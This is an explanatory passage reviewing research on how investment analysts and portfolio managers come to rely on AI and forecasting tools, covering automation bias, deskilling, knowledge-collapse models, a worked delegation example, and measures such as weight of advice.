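# How investment professionals come to depend on automated decision tools, and how that dependence is measured

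## Reliance, dependency and lost judgement in investment work

Investment professionals make forecasts and choices about money that usually belongs to someone else. Securities analysts study companies, estimate their future earnings and recommend whether to buy or sell their shares or bonds. Portfolio managers decide what a fund holds and in what proportions. Traders choose when, where and how much to trade. Financial advisers recommend investments that they judge suitable for each client. People in all these jobs now use software that does some of the analysis and decision-making. Researchers have begun to ask whether these professionals come to depend on it and whether their own judgement weakens as a result.

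### The tools

Finance has used algorithms such as quantitative screens and forecasting models for decades, as Sisodia (2026) notes in a review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*. A quantitative screen filters or ranks thousands of securities by fixed criteria, such as share price relative to earnings. A forecasting model uses past data to estimate a number, such as next year's profit or the chance that a borrower defaults. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, arrived after 2022 and can work directly on the filings, transcripts, research notes and emails that fill an analyst's day.

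Some firms have built these models into their data platforms. Morgan Stanley's AskResearchGPT answers bankers' and traders' questions from tens of thousands of the bank's own reports. Others use general chat assistants. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* reports that the Spanish fund manager Magallanes gave ChatGPT to its whole staff after some initial scepticism, and that its team compares the gain to having several junior analysts available around the clock. Agents carry out a series of steps with limited supervision. Gregory Bond, chief investment officer of the London investment manager Man Group, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could succeed, but gains may flow to capital and early adopters* that the firm's agents propose hypotheses, write code and run tests beside its human researchers.

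Sisodia sorts the work these tools can do into five layers: retrieving material, transforming it (summaries, drafts, code), analysing it, recommending an action, and taking responsibility for the decision. An analyst who asks for every mention of a supplier in ten years of filings relies on the tool to find them all, but if she asks whether to sell the shares, she relies on it for a recommendation.

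### The terms, with one example

Suppose an analyst who covers a manufacturer forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share for the year, based on the company's accounts and her conversations with management. She then opens her firm's forecasting model, which gives $2.40, and publishes $2.30.

Her 30-cent move is reliance because a tool's output changed her decision. Psychologists studied the same situation with human advisers long before software gave the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes their set-up, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. The analyst moved three quarters of the way to the tool's figure, and researchers call this share the weight of advice. Reliance in this sense is a behaviour and may be right or wrong.

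*Brainrot*, a paper on the cognitive risks of generative AI (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), treats trust as an attitude towards a tool and reliance as the behaviour that trust influences. Reliance does not always match trust. An analyst who doubts the model may still move her number towards the model's because her manager wants an explanation for every difference, and a colleague who trusts the model may be too busy to open it.

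Over-reliance means following a tool when one's own judgement, or a better weighting of the two, would be expected to do better. If past forecasts for similar companies show that the midpoint, $2.20, has the smallest average error, then an analyst who settles on $2.30 relies too much on the model, and one who settles on $2.05 relies too little. Much research on AI advice uses a simpler test. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which over-reliance occurs only when someone whose first answer was correct switches to incorrect advice. If the person and the tool agreed from the start, researchers cannot infer reliance.

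These tests suit questions with a known answer better than they suit forecasts. If the manufacturer reports $1.90, the analyst would have done better to stay at $2.00, but that one result does not show that she was wrong to move towards the model at the time. The definition includes the words "would be expected" for this reason.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool does not flag. An analyst shows it if she has read that a manufacturer lost its largest customer but still publishes the model's estimate of $2.40. She also shows it if the model leaves out a pension shortfall and she never looks for one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment outside finance in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions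 when correcting took extra effort. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even where it outperforms the alternative. An analyst may be showing it if she keeps her own estimate of $2.00 although the model's record on the company is better than hers.

Dependency is a state in which work or the quality of decisions gets worse when the tool is absent or wrong. If an analyst's forecasting model goes offline on the morning of a company's results and her forecast is late or less accurate than usual, she depends on the model. Dependency often begins with cognitive offloading, the handing of a mental task to an external aid. For instance, she might let the model make the seasonal adjustments she used to make by hand. If, after a period of this, she can no longer make them as well as she once could, deskilling has occurred.

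Offloading a task to a tool can do little or no harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard give the example of adults who already know arithmetic using a pocket calculator. They describe deskilling as the gradual, partial loss of a skill as people practise it less. The clearest warning comes from medicine, where one study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

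### Three separate questions

Discussions of dependence often conflate three questions: whether a person uses the tool more, whether that use is excessive, and whether the person's unaided ability has fallen. Chalkidis and Søgaard, for example, define over-reliance as excessive delegation "at the expense of one's own capabilities", which covers both excess and lost ability. The analyst's case shows why it helps to treat these questions separately.

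Suppose that over two years an analyst goes from consulting a model for one forecast in five to consulting it for every forecast, and her average error falls from 20 cents to 12. These figures don't show that her use is excessive, and she may still be using the model too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from the AI, while it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. However, when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time. Answering questions differs from investing, but the result is a reason not to assume that heavy use is over-use.

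Suppose an analyst always adopts the model's forecast, when averaging it with her own would give the smallest error. She relies on the model too much. But if the model is unavailable for a month and she forecasts as accurately as she did before she had it, she has not lost any ability. Her mistake is in how she weighs the two forecasts, and better information about the model's record might correct it.

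Analysts can also lose skill without relying on a tool too much. An analyst may stop building her own revenue projections because the firm's model makes better ones, and find three years later that she builds them badly, even though following the model was the right choice each time. How much the loss matters depends on how often the model fails and whether she can tell when it has. Sisodia argues more generally that firms expect people supervising a system to take over when it breaks down, but people who have never practised the task may be least able to do so at that moment.

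Dependency is also different from lost ability. If a model lets an analyst cover 40 companies where she once covered 15, her firm depends on it because her output would fall sharply without it, even though she can still analyse any single company as well as ever.

A junior analyst who has always had the model has no earlier unaided performance to compare with. She may never have acquired the skill, and only a comparison with people who trained without the tool could show this. Morningstar warns that AI is taking over the tasks through which junior staff learned to think, while increasing demand for people who can check its output. The argument is plausible, but it is based on which tasks the tools take over, not on a measurement of anyone's skill.

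### Why investment judgement is hard to assess

All of this assumes that someone can tell a good judgement from a bad one. That is difficult in investing, partly because luck affects results more than skill does over a short period. A purchase with a 60% chance of gaining 10% and a 40% chance of losing 10% is a good one, because its expected gain is 2%. But an analyst who follows a sound model and makes that purchase may well lose money and conclude that she relied on the model too much. If a poor model produces a run of lucky results, she may conclude that she relied on it too little.

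It can take decades to tell whether a tool improves a portfolio manager's decisions. For example, a manager might pick correctly 50% of the time alone and 55% with a tool, which would be a valuable improvement in this business. To distinguish that difference from chance with ordinary statistical confidence (a gap of two standard errors), an observer would need about 800 independent decisions with the tool and another 800 without it. A manager who makes 40 such decisions a year would need 20 years for each half of the comparison, and the tool would have changed many times by then.

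There are also fewer independent decisions than there appear to be. Bond told Korea JoongAng Daily that a strategy that holds each position for six months has produced perhaps a hundred observations in all of modern market history, and that 50 markets driven by the same global forces are not 50 independent experiments. AI makes ideas easy to generate, but, as Bond noted, testing more of them does not make market evidence accumulate any faster. If a worthless idea passes a test one time in twenty, testing ten worthless ideas will usually produce no false successes, while testing a thousand will produce about fifty.

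Companies eventually publish their actual earnings, so researchers can check an earnings forecast more easily than an investment decision. This makes forecasts attractive to study. However, a forecast is only one part of a decision. An analyst can be right about earnings and still be wrong about the share price if other investors expected the same number.

The quality of the tool is also often uncertain, which makes it impossible to say how much reliance is appropriate. Quantitative managers usually test a model on historical data, but Morningstar gives two reasons why this fails for generative AI. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its training text may already contain the outcome of the test period, such as a company's collapse, so the model could be recalling the outcome rather than predicting it.

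Many investors may share a tool or the data behind it. Quantitative investors call the effect crowding. Davies (2026) explains in *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* that they apply similar mathematics to the same datasets and reach the same positions. When something goes wrong, they all try to sell at once and lose more than they expected. Language models could widen the problem. The three largest suppliers of model access account for 54% of the supplier relationships that UK financial firms reported to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility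 if they react in unison.

When analysts share a model, they lose the consensus as an independent check on their own forecasts. If ten analysts all move to the same model's forecast of $2.40, each can take reassurance from the consensus, although it now reflects little more than one opinion. Each may be relying sensibly on the best forecast available, but together they expose a great deal of money to a single error.

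### How firms use the tools in 2026

Investment professionals currently use AI mostly for research support. Market participants told S&P Global, the ratings and data company, this year that their most common uses were summarising research, reviewing documents, finding information and monitoring markets. Even regular users said they check outputs against established data. Adoption is uneven, partly because some firms restrict public chat tools or require strict approval. Morningstar looked at about 3,200 fund strategies and interviewed managers between January and April 2026. It found meaningful integration of AI at fewer than 20 firms, most of them long-established quantitative firms. Yet nearly every manager claims to use AI in some form, so that claim alone is weak evidence of reliance.

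Large hedge funds set a similar limit. Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from using it to form the investment case, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Some of its teams have nevertheless built AI versions of themselves that conduct research independently. At the same conference, Bond warned of "cognitive surrender", his term for employees becoming overly dependent on AI output.

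Tools that make the decision themselves are rarer. In the summer of 2026, Ai Funds launched an exchange-traded fund whose in-house agent, BAILA, manages the portfolio autonomously. In The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, the company's chief executive, Tal Schwartz, contrasts this with the "AI-assisted" products that make up most of the market, in which a person makes the decision using the software's suggestions. Agents in UK finance also mostly assist people. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 80% of firms that answered the full Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, but only 2% reported any with broad autonomy. However, *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

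The fact that a person signed off on a decision doesn't show how much the tool contributed to it. These accounts come largely from the firms themselves, and they describe who approves a trade, which is easier to observe than what influenced that person. Research support can shape an analyst's judgement before she knows she has one. In the example, she wrote down $2.00 before she opened the model, so the model's influence was visible. If she had started from an AI summary of the accounts that left out the lost customer, her "own" first estimate might have been $2.30, and comparing her forecasts from before and after she saw the model would have missed most of her reliance on AI.

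## Theories of how dependency forms

An analyst who starts by consulting a model now and then can end up unable to work well without it. Several theories explain how this happens. Most are older than language models and come from studies of control rooms, cockpits and accounting firms. The theories differ on whether the change is in the user's skill, attention, memory or incentive to learn, so they make different predictions about tool tenure, which is how long, or how many times, a person has used a particular tool. Tool tenure differs from years in the profession, since a fund manager with 25 years of experience may have had her current software for six months.

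### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Because the operators no longer run the process by hand, their skills deteriorate. Their knowledge also fades, since people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Yet taking over in abnormal conditions demands more skill than ordinary running does. The operators also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. When plants were run by hand, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel before taking control.

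Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A firm also usually automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is right, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. A portfolio manager who approves trades from a model that weighs 200 variables is in a similar position. She can ask whether a trade looks acceptable, but she cannot rework the calculation in her head.

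On this account, dependency grows the longer someone uses a tool, even if reliance stays the same. An operator who lets an automated system run the plant from the first day may rely on it no more in the fifth year, but by then he is less able to run the plant himself. Better tools make the problem worse because they give him fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, and suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She also reported a concern that the first people to supervise an automated system bring skills from years of manual work, which later generations will not have. A firm that tests its analysts soon after buying a tool may therefore find no loss of skill and wrongly conclude that none will follow.

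An analyst who spends the day questioning a chat assistant and editing its drafts is more actively involved than a plant operator watching a dial, so the argument fits AI agents better than chat assistants. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to people who must approve an agent's steps one after another while the agent produces records faster than they can read them. It argues that these users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. This is a position paper that draws largely on studies of other kinds of work, so it makes the mechanism plausible for investment agents but does not measure it there.

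### Attention and memory

A person can miss a tool's error without having lost any skill. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automated and decision-support systems and traced many of users' mistakes to attention. When someone has several tasks at once and the tool performs well, she turns to the tasks that seem to need her more. She checks the tool less often and does not notice when it fails. Psychologists call this complacency, and it contributes to automation bias.

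Suppose 15 of an analyst's companies report results in one week, and a model copies the figures from their filings into her spreadsheets. She checks every figure for the first three companies, finds no mistakes, and checks only the totals for the other 12. Experience may not prevent this. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

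The theory predicts that the longer analysts use a tool that seems to work, the less they check its output. However, attention can return much faster than a lost skill, and an analyst who finds a serious mistake can start checking everything the next day. Checking less may also be sensible. If the model gets one figure in 1,000 wrong and each check takes a minute, an analyst will spend more than 16 hours, on average, finding one error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the error would cost.

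Cognitive offloading also deepens dependence by weakening memory. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) describes this process using research on the "Google effect", the tendency to remember where to find information instead of the information itself. Colleagues divide up what they remember too, with one analyst knowing the accounting rules and another the industry, but this works because each contributes something. A person who relies on a search engine stops contributing, remembers less and so relies on it more. She may not realise this, because finding answers quickly makes people overconfident about their own knowledge.

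*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study in accounting, describes a similar loop in which growing reliance makes both workers and their organisation complacent. Workers pay less attention to what they are doing, to maintaining their competence and to assessing the output, and their skills erode. Both they and their managers may fail to acknowledge the loss. A firm that only asks its analysts whether their skills have declined could therefore be wrongly reassured.

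### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, two accounting researchers, published the theory of technology dominance in 1998, partly to explain why major professional firms had all but abandoned systems that captured specialists' expertise. The firms had promoted these systems a decade earlier, in the 1980s, as a way to reduce labour costs. The theory therefore had to explain why professionals ignore a tool as well as why they follow one.

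Under the theory of technology dominance, reliance on a decision tool depends on four conditions. Task experience is how far the user has developed their own strategies for the task, and task complexity is how mentally demanding the task is. Familiarity is how comfortable the user is with the tool from past use or training. Cognitive fit is how closely the tool's method of solving the problem matches the one an expert would usually use. Because many experienced professionals do not know the best method, Sutton and colleagues later replaced cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", which depends on what the user believes an expert would do.

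A beginner relies on the tool because she has no other feasible way to do the task. As she gains experience, she relies on it less. An experienced user relies on it only when the task is complex, she knows the tool, and its method roughly matches her own reasoning. These conditions hardly matter for a beginner. A veteran credit analyst might ignore a model when she assesses a simple loan but consult it about a company with 12 layers of debt, provided that the model starts from cash flows, as she would.

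The theory predicts that experts who work with the tool as they would with a colleague will make better decisions. Novices who use an expert-level tool risk making worse ones, because they cannot tell whether their inputs or the tool's answers are sensible. The theory also predicts that, over the long term, novices will fail to develop the expertise that the task used to teach, and experts will lose theirs during long periods in which the system does the work. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) argues that if people no longer gain skill from experience, eventually every user is effectively a beginner and has to rely on the tool. Arnold and Sutton also predicted that a profession's knowledge would grow more slowly if its members used such tools widely for a long time, but this is very difficult to test because nobody can observe the same profession without the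 tools.

Professional experience and tool tenure can have opposite effects on reliance. More experience reduces reliance, at least among people with little experience, while familiarity with a tool raises it among experienced people who face complex tasks. Experience and tenure usually grow together because every year with a tool is also a year in the job, so researchers who measure only one may attribute the other's effect to it. Sutton and colleagues report good support for the conditions overall, but two of the most complete tests could not assess familiarity, the condition closest to tool tenure, because every participant rated it as high. Williams analysed more than 4,900 transactions at an organisation that used a decision aid and found that people relied less on the aid when its workings were more complex. This is consistent with the idea that users want to be able to follow a tool's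 reasoning.

### Time pressure and accountability

Dirk Lindebaum, a management scholar, and three colleagues proposed in 2026 that generative AI's effect on managers' practical wisdom depends on the conditions in which they use it. Managers gain this wisdom from experience, reflection and dealing with others, according to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). In their model, a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. She stops asking important questions, seeking other views and learning from real interactions, and gradually loses the ability to acquire knowledge for herself. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling".

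They argue that AI can instead strengthen judgement when managers know they will have to answer for their decisions. AI systems often can't explain their answers well, so a manager who must justify her decision has to supply the explanation herself, which makes her examine the reasoning more closely. This is harder because it takes persistent effort.

One investment firm, or one person, could follow both paths. An analyst with 20 minutes to publish a note on a company's results may paste in the AI's reading of them. The next day, before defending a purchase to an investment committee, she may ask the AI to argue against it, much as Citadel encourages its teams to do. If Lindebaum and colleagues are right, how two years with the tool affect her will depend on how she uses it.

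Accountability can also increase reliance. Sutton and colleagues observed in 2018 that organisations increasingly expected professionals to use AI systems and to justify any decision not to use them. An analyst who has to explain only her disagreements with a model has a reason to agree with it. Accountability can help only if she has to defend her decisions whether or not they match the model's.

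### Knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to study what happens to the knowledge that people share. Investing is one of their examples. To invest well, a person needs general knowledge, such as how bonds and options work and what risks the economy faces, and knowledge of her own context, such as her tolerance for risk and how long she can leave the money invested. They assume that knowledge of context has no value without general knowledge, and that general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

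People who study a problem learn about their own situation and also add a little to general knowledge. Each person's addition is too small to benefit her, so she decides how hard to study by considering only her own case. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes studying less worthwhile. People then study less and still decide well, but general knowledge shrinks, which eventually makes personal advice less useful to everyone. This harm occurs without anyone being biased or mistaken, because no individual has a reason to consider how studying less affects others.

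The model measures general knowledge, X, by the precision of the community's best estimate. From one period to the next, it changes as follows:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the size of the group that pools its knowledge, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date. The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when its reward falls. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, preserving it takes effort in proportion to X², while people choose effort in proportion to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, and a small stock dwindles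 to nothing. A large stock can survive only if the AI's accuracy stays below a certain threshold. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but cannot eliminate it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured this elasticity, so the model shows that collapse is possible but not that it is likely. They also dispute its assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where the stock no longer falls to zero but human knowledge still erodes unless AI's contributions are a perfect substitute for human effort. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so it has no older experts to teach younger ones. Professional rules may also help. According to the Stone Center's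 *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training.

CFA Institute's *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay for investment professionals, applies the model to their industry. It adds that firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior employees, which weakens the apprenticeships that pass on unwritten knowledge. But funds keep their best research private because they profit from knowing things that others do not, so the model suits shared basics, such as how to read a bank's accounts, better than one fund's view of one bank. The model predicts that people put in less effort of their own as tools become more accurate. It makes no prediction about an individual's time using a tool, because each person in it lives for a single period.

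### The case for delegating

Much of the behaviour these theories describe is also what a sensible person would choose. If a model's forecasts are wrong by 10 cents on average and an analyst's by 20, her clients are better off if she follows the model than if she ignores it to stay in practice.

An analyst who no longer copies figures from filings can also use the time to talk to a company's suppliers and customers, and get better at a part of the job that the tool does not do. Kallel and El Louadi cite field evidence that, with AI, customer-support agents resolved problems faster and professionals wrote better documents in less time. They note that the knowledge-collapse mechanism would fail if people systematically put the effort they save into work that adds to shared knowledge. Even the CFA Institute essay says that outsourcing work to tools is not a problem in itself. However, productivity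 studies measure output, which does not show whether anyone spent the saved hours learning.

Some skills are not worth keeping when a tool can replace them. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, calculators do little harm because they are highly reliable, the skill they replace is narrow, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Automating the copying of figures into a spreadsheet comes close to meeting these conditions, but automating judgments about whether a company's managers are honest does not.

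Experiments have found that people may abandon a tool after they see it make a mistake. This reaction, called algorithm aversion, could stop dependency early. But users have to see the error and blame the tool, and it may take a year to find out that an investment forecast was wrong. Users can also abandon a good tool, since even good investment tools have runs of bad luck.

Other professionals deliberately limit their use. *The human side of generative artificial intelligence in business* (2026) describes strategy consultants who decided which tasks should involve generative AI. The evidence comes from interviews, focus groups and diaries, so it shows how the consultants understood their own choices. They may choose less carefully under pressure.

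The case for delegating is weaker when the person who delegates will not bear the later consequences. An analyst who plans to change jobs in two years has little reason to preserve a skill that her firm will need in ten. She also cannot account for a decline in her skill that she has not noticed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model shows how delegation and skill can affect each other. Its numbers are all invented, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about real analysts.

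Let S be the number of acceptable forecasts that an analyst would produce in 100 without help. She starts at 80, and her firm's tool scores 90. The share of work she delegates, d, rises with the tool's lead over her:

d = k × (90 − S), up to a maximum of 1

If she did everything herself, practice would keep her skill at 80. If she delegated everything, her skill would eventually fall to 40. In general it moves towards 80 − 40d, and covers half of the remaining distance each quarter:

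S(next) = S + ½ × (80 − 40d − S)

A cautious analyst delegates an extra 1.5% of her work for each point of the tool's lead (k = 0.015), while an eager analyst delegates an extra 3% (k = 0.03).

| Quarter | Cautious: skill | Cautious: share delegated | Eager: skill | Eager: share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 15% | 80 | 30% |
| 1 | 77 | 20% | 74 | 48% |
| 2 | 75 | 23% | 67 | 68% |
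| 4 | 71 | 28% | 52 | 100% |
| 8 | 68 | 34% | 41 | 100% |
| Long run | 65 | 38% | 40 | 100% |

The cautious analyst's skill eventually settles, while the eager analyst's keeps falling until she delegates everything. When an analyst loses a point of skill, the tool's lead grows by a point and she delegates more, which lowers the level her skill is moving toward by 40k points. This further loss is 0.6 of a point for the cautious analyst, so her losses shrink, and 1.2 points for the eager analyst, so her losses grow. The threshold between the two outcomes is k = 0.025. The cautious analyst would also lose more skill with a better tool, settling at 50 if the tool scored 100.

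The eager analyst may still be better off relying on the tool. In a normal quarter, 90 of every 100 forecasts she makes with it are acceptable, compared with 80 when she used to work alone. If the tool fails for a quarter after her own skill has fallen to 40, she makes 40 fewer acceptable forecasts than she once did. On average, she comes out ahead if the tool fails in fewer than one quarter in five. But tools may fail when bad forecasts cost the most, such as in a crisis that makes past data useless. If each bad forecast in those quarters costs ten times as much, she comes out ahead only if the tool fails in fewer than one quarter in 41.

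The cautious analyst is safer if the tool fails because she can still score 65. In a normal quarter, however, she produces only about 74 acceptable forecasts, fewer than before she had the tool, because she still does more than 60% of the work herself and has become worse at it. This result depends on how much skill she loses. If full delegation reduced her skill by 10 points instead of 40, she would produce slightly more than 80. The model leaves out the time both analysts save, any new skills they build with the tool, and the possibility that they trust it less after it makes a mistake.

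### Rival predictions about tool tenure

If dependency forms mainly through fading skill, complacency or offloading, people should rely on a tool more the longer they use it. An analyst would follow the tool more often and check it less in her third year of using it than in her first, even if the tool had not improved. An increase alone would not prove dependency, though, because someone who learns that a tool is good will also follow it more.

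If people react strongly to a tool's mistakes, their reliance on it falls suddenly after a visible error and perhaps recovers slowly. An analyst's last few experiences with the tool should then predict her reliance better than how long she has used it.

An analyst's reliance may also level off, either because she has reached a balance or because she already delegates everything. Her usage records could look equally flat in both cases. The difference would appear when the tool was unavailable. In the worked example, one analyst would then score 65 and the other 40.

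Finally, users may become more selective, following the tool more where it is strong and less where it is weak. The consultants described this pattern, and Lindebaum and colleagues would expect it of managers who must defend their decisions. An analyst who becomes more selective might show no change in average reliance over three years. To detect the improvement, researchers would have to compare her responses to good and bad advice.

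## Ways to measure reliance and dependency

To choose between the rival predictions about tool tenure, researchers need to know how much an analyst follows a tool, how much she should follow it, and how well she works without it. No single measure covers all three. Most measures also come from experiments on non-professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies of AI advice, 20 of which recruited lay people or online crowd workers.

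### Weight of advice

When a tool's advice is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An analyst who changes her estimate from $2.00 to $2.30 after seeing the tool's estimate of $2.40 has a weight of advice of 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way to the tool's figure. She would score 0 if she ignored the tool and 1 if she adopted its figure. A score below 0 means she moved away from the tool's figure, and a score above 1 means she moved past it.

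People usually give advice less weight than this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.30 for advice in general, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI.

The weight of advice formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice. Researchers therefore lose every case in which the tool confirms the analyst's view, although the confirmation may stop her from looking further. Very small gaps between the first estimate and the advice can also distort the result. If an analyst first estimates $2.00, the tool gives $2.02, and she publishes $2.05 after a call with a supplier, her weight of advice is 2.5. Researchers often reset values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, which can hide how strongly people react.

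One measure of reliance divides the distance an analyst moved from her initial estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance left between her final estimate and the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether she stopped short of the advice or overshot it. If she starts at $2.00 and the advice is $2.40, she scores 0.75 whether she ends at $2.30 or $2.60.

Regression can measure reliance without dividing by the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to repeat the task after a two-week break with an AI's predictions in view. In their regression, the experts' first estimates and the AI's predictions had nearly equal influence on the final estimates. The method gives a steadier average for a group, but it does not show how much an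 expert relied on the AI in any one case.

All of these methods need a first estimate that the tool has not influenced. An analyst at work has little reason to write one down before she opens the tool, and a researcher who asks her to do so changes how she works.

### The best weight

A weight of 0.75 looks high beside the usual 0.30, but whether it is too high depends on how accurate the analyst and the tool are. Suppose that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so that the size of one says nothing about the other. If the analyst puts a weight w on the tool, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the tool's. Her expected squared error is then:

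(1 − w)² × P + w² × T

P is the variance of her errors, which is their average squared size, and T is the variance of the tool's. Raising w shrinks the part of the error that comes from her and enlarges the part that comes from the tool. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)P + 2wT = 0, which gives w = P / (P + T)

The best weight on the tool is therefore the person's share of the total error variance. If she and the tool are equally accurate, the weight is one half, and she should publish the midpoint of the two estimates.

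Now suppose that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $0.30 for the analyst's errors and $0.20 for the tool's. The best weight on the tool is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.69, which gives a forecast of $2.28, close to her $2.30. At her weight of 0.75, the standard deviation of her final errors is 16.8 cents, against 16.6 at the best weight. At the usual weight of 0.30 it would be 21.8 cents, worse than the 20 cents she would get by copying the tool.

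This holds even if the company reports $2.05, which would mean her first forecast missed by only 5 cents and her published one by 25. If errors follow a bell curve, an analyst who uses a weight of 0.75 will miss by 25 cents or more about one time in seven, so a single miss of this size is weak evidence against using that weight.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate these standard deviations from past forecasts. With 20 past forecasts, each estimate could easily be off by 16%. The calculated best weight might then fall anywhere from 0.54 to 0.81, but using either extreme would add less than a cent to the standard deviation of her final errors. Moderate over-reliance on a number is therefore hard to detect and often adds little error.

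Correlated errors matter more. An analyst and a model that read the same company guidance will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If C is the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, the best weight becomes:

w = (P − C) / (P + T − 2C)

If the errors in the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the tool rises from 0.69 to 0.86, and combining the forecasts is barely more accurate than copying the tool (an error of 19.6 cents against 20). At a correlation of two thirds, the best weight reaches 1 and the analyst's own forecast adds nothing. Above that, the best weight exceeds 1 because the tool tends to err in the same direction as the analyst, but by less. If her forecast is below the tool's, the tool's is probably too low as well. An analyst who starts from the tool's summary of the accounts may raise this correlation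 without noticing, and so make her own view less useful as a check.

The right level of reliance also rises when the tool improves or the analyst gets worse. If the tool's standard deviation falls from $0.20 to $0.10 while its errors remain independent of hers, the best weight rises from 0.69 to 0.90. If the tool stays the same and her own standard deviation grows from $0.30 to $0.40, the best weight rises from 0.69 to 0.80. An increase in her weight of advice over several years could therefore mean that the tool improved, that she lost skill, or that she began to follow the tool too much.

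### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Many investment judgements have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a borrower will default within a year. For these, researchers commonly report how often people's final answers match the tool's (the agreement fraction) and how often people change their answer after seeing the tool's (the switch fraction). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found each measure in eight of its 22 studies, and notes that neither shows whether the person was right to agree or switch.

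Suppose three credit analysts, Ruth, Owen and Dana, each assess 100 borrowers and then see a tool's predictions. Each analyst's first answer matches the tool's for 70 borrowers, and the analyst keeps those answers. For the other 30, the tool is right 20 times and the analyst's first answer is right 10 times.

| | Ruth | Owen | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the tool is right (20 cases) | 14 | 18 | 20 |
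| Switches when the tool is wrong (10 cases) | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct advice accepted | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Correct final answers out of 30 | 18 | 26 | 20 |

Ruth and Owen each switch 20 times and end up agreeing with the tool on 90 borrowers, so they have the same agreement and switch fractions, but Owen gets eight more answers right.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the two percentages in the table. Relative AI reliance is how often a person accepts correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance is how often a person rejects wrong advice after a correct first answer. Both measures exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree. They also require people to answer before seeing the advice, because otherwise a researcher cannot distinguish someone whom the tool misled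 from someone who would have been wrong anyway.

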